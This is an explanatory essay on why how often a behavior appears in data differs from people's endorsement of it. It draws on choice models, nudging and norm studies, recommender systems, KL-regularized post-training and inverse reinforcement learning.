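# Telling how common a behavior is in data from how far people endorse it

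## What do frequency and endorsement each measure?

The frequency of a behavior is the number or share of records in a dataset that show it. Endorsement is a person's approval of a behavior when they consider it with enough information and time. Many computer systems learn what people want from records of what they did, and designers often take high frequency as a sign of endorsement. Suppose a machine has to use an office's log of 1,000 lunch orders, 800 for pizza and 200 for salad, to learn what the staff want. It would be natural to conclude that they want pizza, by about four to one.

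Maybe they do, but 800 is a count of lines in a file, and many things besides people's opinions of pizza can affect that count.

### From a view to a count

The lunch log doesn't record how strong a person's view of lunch is. A woman who has looked forward to her salad since ten o'clock and a man who would eat anything each add one line. Some of the staff have never tried the salad, so their view of it is a guess.

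The options available can also greatly distort how well the frequency of a choice reflects people's tastes. In *Effects of increasing the availability of vegetarian options on main meal choices*, Arrazat, Cambriels and colleagues (2024) doubled the vegetarian share of the main meals in a French university cafeteria, from 24% to 48%, without telling the students. Across 37,299 meals, the vegetarian share of what students took rose from 23% to 45%, but their average rating of the meal they had picked barely changed, from 4.09 out of 5 to 4.13. Judging by sales alone, the taste for vegetarian food would seem to have doubled in two weeks. The study had no comparison cafeteria, and the researchers could not record which dishes remained when each student reached the counter, so part of the match between menu and choice may come from latecomers taking what was left. This limits what the study can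 show about the psychology behind the choices, but it does not make the sales figures a better guide to taste.

In *The effect of increasing availability of vegetarian meals on their sales*, Becker, Garnett and colleagues (2026) studied six English staff cafeterias that replaced one meat or fish dish a day with a vegetarian one, starting in a random order. The odds that a customer bought a vegetarian meal rose by 41%. They note that preference may partly explain the rise, because a customer's favorite among the day's dishes is more likely to be vegetarian when more of the dishes are. A count of meals sold can therefore reflect people's preferences accurately, but only their preferences among the dishes on offer.

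The way options are presented also affects what people choose, even when the options stay the same. A default is the option that takes effect unless a person picks another. Hansen, Schilling and Malthesen (2019), in *Nudging healthy and sustainable food choices*, randomized the lunch question on the registration forms for three Danish conferences. One version announced a non-vegetarian buffet and invited people to ask for a vegetarian dish, and the other did the reverse. Everyone could get the non-default lunch by filling in a line on the form. Among the 330 people who replied, 6% of those given the non-vegetarian default ended up with the vegetarian lunch, compared with 87% of those given the vegetarian default.

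Researchers use two terms, propensity and base rate, to describe what happened in these studies. The propensity of an option is the probability that a person saw it at all, and the same word is used for the probability that a behavior was recorded. The base rate is how often people would take an option if its value made no difference to them, because of availability, defaults or past repetition. If an office caterer offers pizza daily and salad on Mondays, pizza has a high base rate regardless of how much people like it, and a learner with access to the menus can correct for that.

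Then the person acts, and may do so for reasons that have little to do with their original view. One reason is habit, a tendency to repeat an action in a familiar setting, which comes from past repetition and can outlast the goal. Someone who started ordering pizza because the salad was limp may still order it a year after the kitchen improved the salad. Someone else may be buying the pizza for a colleague. Hu, Koren and Volinsky describe the same problem in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, which covers their work on a recommender for television shows. A purchase may be a gift, a viewer may watch a program only because the television was already on that channel, and the television may be on while the viewer is asleep.

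Records don't capture everything people do. Staff who bring sandwiches from home don't appear in the lunch log, and they may well be the people who like the caterer least. The gap can be wider with written records, because people choose what is worth writing down and rarely post about an ordinary lunch. Reporting bias is this gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them.

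Records can also multiply without anyone placing a new order. An office assistant sets up a standing order for Friday pizzas and the software copies it every week, or somebody exports the March data twice. Deduplication, which means removing exact or near copies from a dataset, removes the second March export. It can also remove real orders, because identical orders from two people look the same as one order stored twice.

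Finally, someone has to decide what the learner counts. If 20 people each order pizza 40 times and 200 of their colleagues each order one salad, pizza leads 800 to 200 by number of orders, but salad leads 200 to 20 by number of people. Both counts are correct, but they measure different things, and a designer who never chooses between them still ends up using one.

### Frequency, preference and endorsement

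A preference is a comparison. A person prefers salad to pizza if they would take the salad when offered both on equal terms. Economists call a preference "revealed" when they infer it from what someone chose rather than from what the person said. Preference and endorsement are facts about people, whereas frequency is a fact about a dataset. The lunch log is enough to show that any two of the three can differ.

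How often people choose something can differ from how much they prefer it. For example, an office orders 200 lunches a day for five days from a caterer who offers pizza every day but salad only on Monday. Everyone chooses salad on Monday, so the log for the week shows 800 pizzas and 200 salads, even though everyone prefers salad.

A person can prefer something without endorsing that preference. Suppose a man can choose pizza or salad at work every day, and he always picks pizza because at noon he wants it more. Asked on a Sunday, with his doctor's letter in front of him, he says he wishes he ate salad at work and would be glad if the office stopped ordering pizza. His orders reveal a preference that he does not endorse. Philosophers disagree about whether his Sunday judgment deserves more weight than the one he makes at noon.

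The Danish conferences are a real example of frequency and endorsement differing. At the third one, Hansen and colleagues told attendees about the experiment and its result, then asked whether they approved of making the vegetarian buffet the default. Among people who had received the form with the meat default, 12.5% had ordered vegetarian, but 94% of those who were at the conference to answer the question approved of the change. Some of that approval may be politeness toward the researchers, and approving of a default that anyone can decline is a weaker endorsement than approving of a meatless lunch for oneself. Still, the researchers could not have inferred this approval from the lunch orders alone.

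A stated preference is what someone reports preferring, and it is not always an endorsement. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) notes that such reports tend to reflect ideals, intentions or socially desirable answers. An employee who ticks "salad" on a wellness survey with the manager nearby has stated a preference, perhaps without having thought about it.

### What people do and what people approve of

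Social psychologists ran into the same confusion when studying groups. In *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990) argued that the word "norm" had been used for two different things. A descriptive norm is what people in a group commonly do, while an injunctive norm is what they approve of. They observed that the two are easy to mix up because what people approve of is often what they typically do.

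Littering shows that frequency and endorsement can differ, since most people disapprove of it and plenty of people do it. In one of the 1990 studies, experimenters either littered or swept the floor of a hospital parking garage, then left handbills on the windshields of 139 visitors. In the littered garage, 41% of drivers dropped the handbill on the ground, compared with 11% in the clean one. The rubbish seems unlikely to have changed anyone's opinion of littering. FORRT's *A focus theory of normative conduct*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one replication attempt, by Bergquist and colleagues in 2021, with mixed results. People again littered less in clean surroundings, but the attempt did not confirm the original claim that a single piece of litter in a clean place reduces littering further.

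A later experiment compared the two kinds of norm. Visitors to Arizona's Petrified Forest National Park were taking more than a ton of fossil wood a month, and the park's signs told them how much previous visitors had stolen. In *Managing social norms for persuasive impact*, Cialdini, Demaine and colleagues (2006) placed marked pieces of wood along three paths, rotated different signs at the entrances over five weekends, and counted the missing pieces after each two-hour block. The experiment included 2,655 visitors. Where the sign said that many past visitors had removed wood, 7.92% of the marked pieces (19 of 240) disappeared. Where it asked people not to remove the wood, beside a picture of a thief's hand under a red bar, 1.67% (5 of 300) disappeared. With two other signs that had gentler wording, one for each kind of norm, about 5% disappeared.

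The numbers of pieces are small enough that one visitor who took many could shift them. The experiment also had no stretch of path without a sign, so we cannot tell from it whether the "many past visitors" message increased theft or merely failed to prevent it. It does show that a statement about how common an act is and a statement about whether people approve of it can go with quite different behavior in the same place.

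According to a footnote in the paper, the marked pieces came from what the park called its "conscience pile", wood that earlier visitors had stolen and then mailed back, often with profuse apologies. Each piece was evidence of one theft and of a person who later regretted it. A log of thefts would not record the regret.

### The data that machines learn from

Lunch orders are a stand-in for four kinds of data, which differ in how much of the person's judgment they carry.

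A demonstration is a recorded sequence of actions from which a designer wants a machine to learn, such as a driver's steering and braking over a whole trip. One way to use demonstrations is to copy them. Another is to work out what the driver was trying to achieve. For that, researchers use a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome or action a number for how good it is; arriving might score high and hitting the curb very low. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means inferring a reward function from observed behavior. It needs some assumption about how actions follow from rewards, and a common one is the Boltzmann model, in which people choose options with probability proportional to the exponential of their reward. With rewards *R* for the two lunches,

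P(pizza) = exp(*R*(pizza)) / [exp(*R*(pizza)) + exp(*R*(salad))].

People choose better options more often, but they still choose worse ones sometimes. The formula can also be used in reverse to infer rewards from observed shares, which makes it both appealing and dangerous. Someone who applied it to the log from the office where salad was available only on Mondays, without knowing the menus, would mistake the absence of salad for a dislike of it.

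A corpus is a large collection of text that developers use to train a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the model learns to predict correctly how an incomplete piece of text from the corpus will continue (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026, *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*). The result is a base model. This objective does not distinguish a sentence that people wrote often because they believed it from one that they wrote often to complain about it. Developers try to teach the model what people approve of in the later stage, post-training, using chosen examples, human ratings or written principles.

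Click logs, which record what users opened, watched, bought or shared, are the data most similar to the lunch log. Hu and colleagues proposed treating the counts in them as measures of confidence, not of liking, because someone may watch their favorite film once and a series they quite like every week. Their model derives two values from each count *r*. The first is a yes-or-no guess about preference, which is "yes" whenever *r* is above zero. The second is the confidence in that guess, 1 + α*r*, with α set to 40 in their experiments. A show that a viewer watched twice gets a "yes" with confidence 81. A show the viewer never watched gets a "no" with confidence of only 1, because the viewer may not have known it existed.

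The strength of the evidence in a click log depends on the type of action as well as on repetition. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) observe in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* that people may reply to a post because it made them angry, or keep watching out of temptation. They fitted a statistical model to Twitter data, treating a post's value to a user as a hidden quantity that actions only partly signal. They found that a retweet was stronger evidence of value than a reply, and a reply was stronger evidence than a click. That ranking depends on their assumption that users do not value posts they mark "See less often", which seems fairly safe.

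Ratings are judgments that people give on request, such as stars for a film or a verdict on which of two chatbot answers is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of post-training, developers collect many such comparisons and use them to learn a reward function, called a reward model, that then guides the language model. A rating is the nearest of the four to endorsement, because someone has at least asked the person to evaluate something. It can still fall well short of endorsement, since a rater comparing two medical answers in half a minute may lack both the information and the time that the definition requires. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (2026) makes the related point that preference judgments are evidence about values but not interchangeable with them.

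### Why counts are tempting

People infer values from counts of behavior, despite the many ways this can go wrong, partly because the counts are available. Most people never rate anything, but everyone who uses a service leaves a record of using it. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) lists among the attractions of revealed preference that it works with data a machine can actually get, and adds that welfare economists have studied the approach thoroughly. The paper also expresses doubt that revealed preferences have much authority over what a machine ought to do, and notes that they are reliable only about choices people meet in real life. Smart and colleagues reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and use preferences as a stand-in.

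Behavior is also harder to fake than a survey answer. Ticking "salad" on a survey takes almost no effort, but faking a taste for salad in the lunch log means eating, or at least buying, a lot of salad. This argument is good for lunches, better for houses and careers, and rather weak for clicks and online comments, which take almost no effort or money to produce.

Counts are often good evidence of what people like. A person who has bought many books by one author probably likes that author, to borrow an example from Hu and colleagues, and a repeated action is more likely to reflect an opinion than a single one. If pizza and salad had been offered side by side every day at the same price, with neither preselected, and if the staff had all tried both and each person had ordered about as often as the others, then the lunch log's 800 pizza orders to 200 salad orders would be hard to explain unless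 most of them preferred pizza at lunch.

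## When does a count of choices show a preference?

We need a rule that connects an option's value to how often people choose it before we can work out from the lunch log how much the staff prefer pizza, or what the same orders would mean if the two dishes were not on equal terms.

### From shares to values

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed the standard rule in 1959. He assumed that the odds between two options stay the same whatever else is on offer. If people take pizza four times as often as salad when those are the only dishes, they should still do so after soup joins the menu. It follows that each option *a* has a positive number *v*(*a*), its desirability, and that people choose it with probability

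P(*a*) = *v*(*a*) / (the sum of *v* over all the options).

Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, derive the Boltzmann model from this rule by making desirability an exponential function of reward. If *u*(*a*) is the value of an option, then

P(*a*) ∝ exp(*u*(*a*)/λ),

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and λ is a positive number that describes how loosely choices follow value. When λ is small, people nearly always take the better option, and when it is large they might as well toss a coin.

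For the lunch log, dividing the formula for pizza by the formula for salad and taking logarithms gives pizza's advantage in value as λ ln(800/200), or λ ln 4, which is about 1.39λ. The result is in units of λ because we can't determine λ from the shares, since careful choosers who mildly prefer pizza can leave the same log as careless choosers who strongly prefer it.

The calculation also treats the office as one person whose choices vary. Suppose 200 people each order on five days. If 160 of them always have pizza and 40 always have salad, the log shows 80% pizza, just as it would if each of the 200 had pizza on four days and salad on one. An advantage of 1.39λ doesn't fit anyone in the first case, because each person always orders the same thing.

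Now suppose the order form lists pizza first with the box already ticked, so that people who valued the two dishes equally would still send back 90% pizza and 10% salad. Those percentages are the base rate, *p*₀, and the choice rule becomes

P(*a*) ∝ *p*₀(*a*) · exp(*u*(*a*)/λ).

Taking logarithms gives

ln P(*a*) = ln *p*₀(*a*) + *u*(*a*)/λ − ln *Z*,

where *Z* is the same for every option and makes the probabilities add up to one. Log frequency is therefore log base rate plus scaled value, minus a constant. Subtracting the equation for salad from the equation for pizza removes the constant:

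*u*(pizza) − *u*(salad) = λ [ln(0.8/0.2) − ln(0.9/0.1)] = λ ln(4/9) ≈ −0.81λ.

The staff prefer salad. The form alone would have brought in 900 pizza orders, and it brought in only 800.

The conclusion depends heavily on the base rate, as other values for the same log show:

| Pizza and salad shares if value made no difference | Pizza's inferred advantage |
|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | +1.39λ |
| 70% and 30% | +0.54λ |
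| 80% and 20% | 0 |
| 90% and 10% | −0.81λ |
| 95% and 5% | −1.56λ |

More orders won't help anyone choose between these rows. A million orders would let us estimate the 80% to within about a tenth of a percentage point, but every row would still fit. Any values *u* will reproduce the log exactly if we set *p*₀(*a*) proportional to P(*a*) · exp(−*u*(*a*)/λ). To infer values from the counts, we therefore also need to know the base rate, or to change it and see how the orders change.

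When Hansen and colleagues switched the default lunch at Danish conferences from non-vegetarian to vegetarian, the vegetarian share rose from 6% to 87%. In log odds, that is a move from −2.75 to +1.90. If each default raised the odds of its own lunch by the same factor, that factor was about ten, and the effect cancels in the average of the two log odds, about −0.4. On that assumption, guests slightly preferred the non-vegetarian lunch, and about 40% would have chosen the vegetarian one on a neutral form. But we can't check that assumption from these two figures, and the estimate would change if the default worked better for meat than for vegetables.

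### The same formula in economics

Economists reached the base-rate formula from a different starting point. In *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, Matějka and McKay consider a person who doesn't know how good each option is and has to spend effort to find out. The effort is λ times the reduction in the person's uncertainty, which is proportional to the expected number of yes-or-no questions the person would need to ask. They proved that this person's best strategy follows exactly the rule above, with *p*₀(*a*) as the probability of picking option *a* before looking into anything.

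Here, λ reflects how hard it is to get information about the options. If it takes no effort, the person always chooses the best option, and if it takes far too much, the person picks whatever looked best beforehand. When nothing distinguishes the options in advance, *p*₀ is the same for all of them and the formula reduces to the Boltzmann model.

Matějka and McKay's model also complicates subtracting the base rate. The order form influenced choices for reasons unrelated to lunch, but in the model *p*₀ rises when a person's beliefs about an option improve. A man may tick pizza without reading the menu because the pizza has been good for two years. Subtracting his whole *p*₀ would discard that judgment.

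If *p*₀ is zero, the person never takes the option, however good it is. Suppose, in an example adapted from Matějka and McKay, that a kitchen's soup is usually poor but excellent on a few days, and its sandwich is always decent. Finding out about the soup isn't worth the trouble, so everyone has the sandwich. Then the kitchen adds a daily special that is either wonderful or awful. People start checking the menu to see which it is, and when they also learn that today's soup is excellent, some of them order it. Soup orders rise from zero because of a new rival, which can't happen under Luce's rule. Nobody ordered soup earlier because nobody had checked it, so it would have been a mistake to conclude that people disliked soup.

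The model also gives a way to measure *p*₀. When two options are equally good, the odds of choosing one over the other equal the ratio of their base rates. If the kitchen put the same sandwich in the pizza boxes and the salad boxes one day without warning, any lean toward the pizza boxes would come from *p*₀. People who knew in advance that the boxes held the same food would have different beliefs, and so a different *p*₀.

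Analysts rarely get such a convenient case. Kristensen and Zhu (2026), in *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models*, studied what an analyst can recover from choices when the choosers' beliefs are also unknown. An analyst who knows little about the structure of the model and has no exclusion restrictions can recover very little. An exclusion restriction is an assumption that some observed variable affects one part of the model but not another, for instance that a dish's position on the form affects *p*₀ but not how the dish tastes. With enough observed variation of this kind, an analyst can recover the parts of value that depend on observed features, even if people's beliefs are wrong. To recover the beliefs as well, the analyst has to assume either that people don't differ in ways the analyst can't see or that their beliefs are not too far from the truth. An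 office where 160 people love pizza and 40 love salad has this kind of hidden difference, so the analyst would need the assumption about beliefs.

There is still a case for using counts directly. Engh (2025), in *Rational Inattention to States and Choice Characteristics*, extends the model to options that are hard to tell apart, and finds that choices then drift toward the most common features. That would seem to make counts less trustworthy, but Engh also shows that a designer can make people better off by shifting what they see toward what they already choose, without estimating the value of anything. So a caterer who only wants to improve next week's menu may not need a full account of the staff's preferences.

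### The same formula in post-training

Developers use the formula in the opposite direction when they post-train language models. They already have a reward model, and they want a language model whose answers score well on it. They start from a reference model, typically one they have already trained on chosen examples. They keep the new model close to the reference because unrestrained training can collapse onto a narrow set of answers that exploit mistakes in the reward model, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains. Most practical methods include a penalty for moving away from the reference, according to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

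The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. Training looks for the model π that maximizes

(average reward) − β · KL(π, π_ref),

where π_ref is the reference model and β sets the weight of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the short derivation. At the maximum, a small change in the probability of any answer *y* brings no net gain, so

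*r*(*y*) − β [ln(π(*y*)/π_ref(*y*)) + 1] + constant = 0,

and rearranging gives

ln π(*y*) = ln π_ref(*y*) + *r*(*y*)/β + constant.

This is the lunch equation, with the reference model's probabilities as the base rate and β in place of λ. An answer can therefore stay common after training because it was common before. If the reference model gives one answer nine times as often as another, the rarer answer's reward must be higher by β ln 9, or about 2.2β, for the two to be equally common after training.

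Unlike the caterer, developers can compute the reference model's probability for any answer. Given that base rate, the log ratio between the new model's probability and the reference model's gives the reward, up to a constant, if training reached the maximum. In practice, training reaches it only approximately. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyzes a case in which the reward is exactly a correction to the reference model's probabilities. It is positive for outputs that the reference model produces too rarely compared with the target, and negative for those it produces too often.

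### Five red discs

Small children seem to make a similar correction. Tamar Kushnir, Fei Xu and Henry Wellman tested this in *Young Children Use Statistical Sampling to Infer the Preferences of Other People*. Three- and four-year-olds watched a squirrel puppet look into a box of toys and take out five red discs. The box held only red discs for some children, half red discs and half blue plastic flowers for others, and only 18% red discs for the rest. The experimenter then put a red disc, a blue flower and a yellow cylinder in front of the child and asked for the one Squirrel liked. Each child did this twice, with different toys the second time.

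The puppet took five discs in every case, so a child who went by the count should have answered the same way for every box. On average, the children picked the disc 0.96 times out of 2 when the box was all red, 1.29 times when it was half red, and 1.67 times when red was rare. A blind hand would draw five red discs in a row every time from the first box, about one time in 32 from the second, and about one time in 5,300 from the third. (The last two figures ignore the small change in the mix as discs leave the box.)

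The Association for Psychological Science's *Preschoolers Use Statistics to Understand Others* describes a similar result with 20-month-olds. An adult took five toys of one kind from a box and played with them happily. That kind made up either 18% or 82% of the box. The toddlers inferred a preference for those toys only when they were scarce.

Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The Child as Econometrician*, showed that Luce's rule in its exponential form can account for the preschoolers' answers. Their model treats each toy in the box as a separate option. If there are *n* red discs and *m* blue flowers, the probability of taking a disc is

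*n* · exp(*u*(disc)) / [*n* · exp(*u*(disc)) + *m* · exp(*u*(flower))],

so the contents of the box act as the base rate. Running the rule backward from the five discs gave predictions close to the children's average answers. That is only a modest success, since there were just three averages to match.

The model missed one detail. When Squirrel took five discs from an all-red box, the children chose the disc a little more often than the model predicted, although taking discs from such a box should not be evidence of a preference. The excess may have been chance. Lucas and colleagues also suggest that the children thought Squirrel could have taken nothing or gone off to do something else, which would make taking discs a choice. Adding one unseen alternative to the model improved the fit. They predict that the excess would disappear if the children knew that Squirrel had to take something.

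People give up this assumption about sampling fairly easily. In *Children and adults can suspend core principles about objects and agents*, participants watched an animated agent take four toys of the rarer kind from a box with 7 of one kind and 31 of the other. Some then saw the agent move toward the common kind when it could choose between one of each. A few such scenes led both children and adults to set aside the usual inference.

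### What was available?

Ecologists have the same problem with animals, and they can't ask an animal what it prefers. A bird that spends 80% of its time in grassland may like grass, or there may be little else nearby. Ecologists usually divide the share of time an animal spends in a habitat by that habitat's share of the available land. In *Resource Selection by the California Condor*, Rivers, Johnson and colleagues (2014) took the natural logarithm of this ratio, so that half the expected use and twice the expected use are equally far from zero. A positive number means the condors selected the habitat, and a negative one means they avoided it. In the lunch log with the 90% base rate, pizza scores ln(80/90), or −0.12, and salad scores ln(20/10), or 0.69. Pizza's score minus salad's is −0.81, as before.

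These scores are only relative. Avgar, Lele and colleagues (2017), in *Relative Selection Strength*, point out that an animal with a 90% chance of selecting one place and an 18% chance of selecting another has the same five-to-one ratio as an animal with chances of 0.5% and 0.1%. Comparing where animals went with what was available cannot distinguish the two cases. Likewise, the lunch log can show that the staff prefer salad to pizza, but not that they like either.

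A more serious objection is that someone has to decide what counts as available, which Avgar and colleagues call a major unresolved problem. Researchers can count the whole study area, only the land near the animal's last known position, or only the places it could have reached in a typical step. This decision can matter a great deal. The office from earlier offered pizza every day and salad only on Monday, when everyone chose salad. An analyst who looked at the whole week might set the base rate at five to one, pizza to salad. Orders were four to one, so salad would come out ahead by only 0.22λ. An analyst who looked at each day separately would see that people had a choice only on Monday, and that all 200 of them took the salad.

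Even a careful definition of what is available may give results that hold in only one place. Cady, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *Generalist bird exhibits site‐dependent resource selection*, used 35,499 radio-tracked locations of 1,725 northern bobwhites, a kind of quail, in two Oklahoma wildlife areas about 140 km apart. They treated the whole of each area as available because the birds could have reached almost any part of it. At one site the birds avoided trees and showed no response to shrubs, while at the other they sought out shrubs and showed no response to trees. Shrub cover was about the same at both sites, but tree cover averaged 9.7% at the first and only 3.3% at the second, and avoidance of trees is hard to detect where there are few of them. Cady and colleagues accept that any boundary on what is available is somewhat subjective.

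For an office lunch, the available options might include the sandwich shop across the street, or exclude the salad that ran out at half past twelve. The menu isn't enough to determine which options were available, because that depends on what people noticed and could get. If some staff left the pizza option ticked by default because they trusted whoever designed the form, part of what looks like the base rate also reflects a decision.

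### Red buses and blue buses

Deciding what was available also means deciding how many options there were. The economist Gerard Debreu raised this problem for Luce's rule in 1960, in an example now known as the red bus and the blue bus. Suppose a traveler is indifferent between a bus and a train, and takes each half the time. The company then adds a second bus that differs only in color, which the traveler doesn't care about. Under Luce's rule, the odds between the train and the first bus must stay even, so the traveler would take each of the three vehicles a third of the time. It would be more natural for the train to keep its half and for the two buses to share the other half.

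Matějka and McKay's model avoids the problem because a person who knows in advance that two options have the same payoff treats them as one, since investigating both would gain them nothing. Matějka and McKay also show that when two options are similar but not identical, the combined probability of choosing either one falls as their payoffs become more alike.

Bobu and colleagues tested this by asking people to pick a route from a picture of a grid. They recruited 80 people online and excluded three who failed an attention check. One group saw two equally short routes around an obstacle, one to the left and one to the right, and 47.5% of those who picked either went left. The other group, 37 people, saw the same two routes plus two more on the right, similar to the original right-hand route and just as short. The researchers used the first group's answers to estimate the relative appeal of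 left and right, so they could predict the second group's choices without knowing why people liked one side better.

The Boltzmann model treats the three right-hand routes as separate options and predicts that 23% of people will go left. Bobu and colleagues' model, LESS, predicts no change from 47.5%. The actual share was 41%, which differed significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the LESS prediction. With 37 people, each person moves the figure by almost three percentage points, so the true share could well be somewhat below 47.5%. That would mean extra copies have a small effect. People also favored one of the three right-hand routes, whereas both models predicted an even split.

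LESS corrects for similarity by dividing each option's exponentiated reward by a measure of how crowded its neighborhood is:

P(route) ∝ exp(*R*(route)) / (total similarity to all routes).

In the experiment, the left route stood alone and had a crowding of one. The three right-hand routes each had a crowding of three, so together they counted as much as a single route. When options vary continuously, the model scores similarity with a bell-shaped curve that is highest for routes with identical features and falls as the features diverge. On a log scale, the correction subtracts the log of the crowding, so it is another base-rate term.

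In the toy box, however, copies did matter. A hand that reaches in without looking will meet more flowers if there are more flowers, whereas a person looking at a map can see that three routes are nearly the same. Whether to count copies depends on how the person chose, and the log may not record that. (Copies of the records themselves are a separate problem, because they change the count after the choice.)

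How a learner treats similar options also affects what it infers about a person. If someone demonstrates a route in a crowded region, a Boltzmann learner treats it as weak evidence, because many neighboring routes would have scored almost as well. It treats a route in an empty region as strong evidence. In simulations, Bobu and colleagues generated 1,200 sets of demonstrations from each model and found that inference worked better when the learner used the model that had produced the data. The correction therefore helps if people group similar options and hurts if they don't. It also relies on features the designer chooses, and two routes that look alike to the designer may seem quite different to the person walking them.

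Tests with a real robot arm gave mixed results. Twelve people guided the arm as it carried a coffee mug, for example keeping it low over a table or away from a laptop. An arm can take too many paths to list, so the researchers compared each demonstration with random samples of possible paths and checked whether the conclusions changed from sample to sample. With one demonstration at a time and small samples, LESS gave steadier conclusions than the Boltzmann model in the table and laptop tasks, but not in a third task, keeping the mug away from the person's body. When the researchers pooled all twelve people's demonstrations, the Boltzmann model was steadier. They think a few demonstrations in empty regions dominated the pooled result. They had no record of the participants' true preferences, so they couldn't tell which model was right.

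## What can inverse reinforcement learning recover from demonstrations?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to work out a person's rewards from a sequence of choices, rather than from a single choice like a lunch order. A driver crossing a city, for example, makes hundreds of small choices, and most of them make sense only because of where they lead. A left turn into a slow street may be worth it to reach the bridge at the far end.

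### From routes to rewards

IRL describes the driver's situation with states (where the car is), actions (which way to turn) and a rule for how actions change the state. A policy is what the driver does in each state. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus all later rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor γ (slightly below 1) once for every step of delay.

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) starts from a person who always acts optimally. In every state, the action this person takes must be worth at least as much as any other. Each of these comparisons constrains the reward function, and any reward function that satisfies all the constraints is a candidate. There are usually a great many candidates. One of them is useless because it gives every outcome a reward of zero, which makes any behavior optimal.

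To break the tie among the candidates, Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function that makes the observed behavior better than the alternatives by the widest margin. A computer can find it efficiently. But this rule assumes that people strongly prefer what they do. If a man takes the bridge out of habit, the chosen reward function will make the tunnel as bad for him as the constraints allow.

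Real drivers also make mistakes, and there may be no informative reward function that makes all their trips optimal. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore assumed only that better routes are more likely. They described each route by 22 features, such as miles of interstate and number of hard left turns. The reward of a route is a weighted sum of its features, θ·*f*, and the learner has to find the weights θ. Probabilities follow the Boltzmann model, applied to whole routes:

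P(route) ∝ exp(θ·*f*(route)).

The learner looks for the weights that maximize the sum of ln P(route) over the recorded trips. It repeatedly compares the average features of those trips with the averages its current weights predict. If drivers make an average of two left turns per trip and the weights predict three, the learner increases the penalty for left turns. It stops when the averages match. Many probability distributions over routes would match them, and the learned distribution is the one with the greatest entropy, meaning that it favors particular routes no more than the matching requires.

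Ziebart and colleagues tried the method on 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, who covered more than 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. They trained the model on a fifth of the usable trips and tested it on the rest. On average, the route the model gave the highest probability matched 78.8% of the distance the driver covered, compared with 72.4% for a model that always predicted the fastest route.

They applied the Boltzmann model to whole routes rather than to each turn, which affects the preferences inferred. Suppose three equally good routes lead to the airport, and two of them begin on the same road. The whole-route model gives each a probability of one third. A turn-by-turn model splits drivers evenly at the first junction, so the route that begins on its own road gets one half and the other two get one quarter each. If drivers actually used all three equally often, fitting the whole-route model would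 imply that they had no preference, while fitting the turn-by-turn model would imply that they preferred the shared road by ln 2, or about 0.7.

### A hundred trips over one bridge

Adding up ln P(route) over the trips is equivalent to multiplying the trips' probabilities, which is correct if the driver chooses each route independently of the others.

Suppose a commuter can go home by a bridge or a tunnel, and the learner is trying to tell whether he values the bridge more by 1 or the tunnel more by 1. With λ, the looseness of choice, also set to 1, he takes the bridge with probability *e*/(1 + *e*), or about 0.73, if he values the bridge more, and 0.27 if he values the tunnel more. A single bridge trip therefore favors the first possibility by *e* to 1, or about 2.7 to 1. A hundred bridge trips favor it by *e*¹⁰⁰ to 1, or about 2.7 × 10⁴³ to 1, which is more certainty than anyone should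 have about a commuter.

Now suppose that he decides afresh on only some mornings and otherwise repeats what he did the day before. If *q* is the chance of a fresh decision, each trip after the first has probability *q* · P(bridge) + (1 − *q*), and the same hundred trips mean much less:

| Chance of a fresh decision on each later trip | Evidence from 100 bridge trips that he prefers the bridge |
|---|---|
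| 100% | 2.7 × 10⁴³ to 1 |
| 20% | 71,000 to 1 |
| 5% | 28 to 1 |
| 0% | 2.7 to 1 |

Standard IRL uses the first row. It treats 100 repetitions of a habit as 100 independent votes for whatever the habit happens to achieve.

The problem gets worse when the learner pools data from different people. Suppose a log contains the commuter's 100 bridge trips and one tunnel trip from each of 30 other drivers. The best-fitting advantage for the bridge is ln(100/30), or +1.2. Counting each driver once would make it ln(1/30), or −3.4. Ziebart and colleagues fitted one set of weights to all their taxi drivers, so drivers with more recorded trips had more influence on those weights. Counting each driver once isn't obviously right either, because it discards most of the evidence from a driver who does reconsider the route every morning.

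Given *q*, a learner could correct for the habit. But it can't infer *q* from a hundred identical trips, because a man who strongly prefers the bridge and makes a new decision every day produces the same log as a man who chose it once and never reconsidered.

### A chooser and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general version of this. They split behavior into a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which turns the reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, habits and biases. The learner is given only the policy, *p*(*R*), and has to recover *R* from it.

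They allowed the learner to know exactly what the person would do in every possible situation, so that more observation couldn't help. Even then, every reward function fits. For any *R* at all, there is a planner that ignores *R* and produces the observed behavior. For the man on the bridge, these explanations all fit perfectly:

- He wants nothing in particular and crosses the bridge by rote.
- He wants to cross the bridge, and he does what he wants.
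- He hates crossing the bridge, and he reliably does what he hates most.

The last one is an example of a general trick. If a planner and reward function fit, so does the reversed reward function paired with a planner that reverses whatever reward function it receives and then plans as the original did. The two reversals cancel, so the behavior is the same.

Not knowing how rational a person is creates a different ambiguity from the familiar ones in IRL. A learner can't detect whether every reward has been doubled, but this is harmless because doubling doesn't change which actions are best. If a person acts optimally, watching them in other environments can narrow down the rewards that a few demonstrations leave open, but this may not help at all when their rationality is unknown. A machine that has to act under this uncertainty also can't guarantee a small loss. Whatever it does, some reward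 function that fits the person's behavior makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

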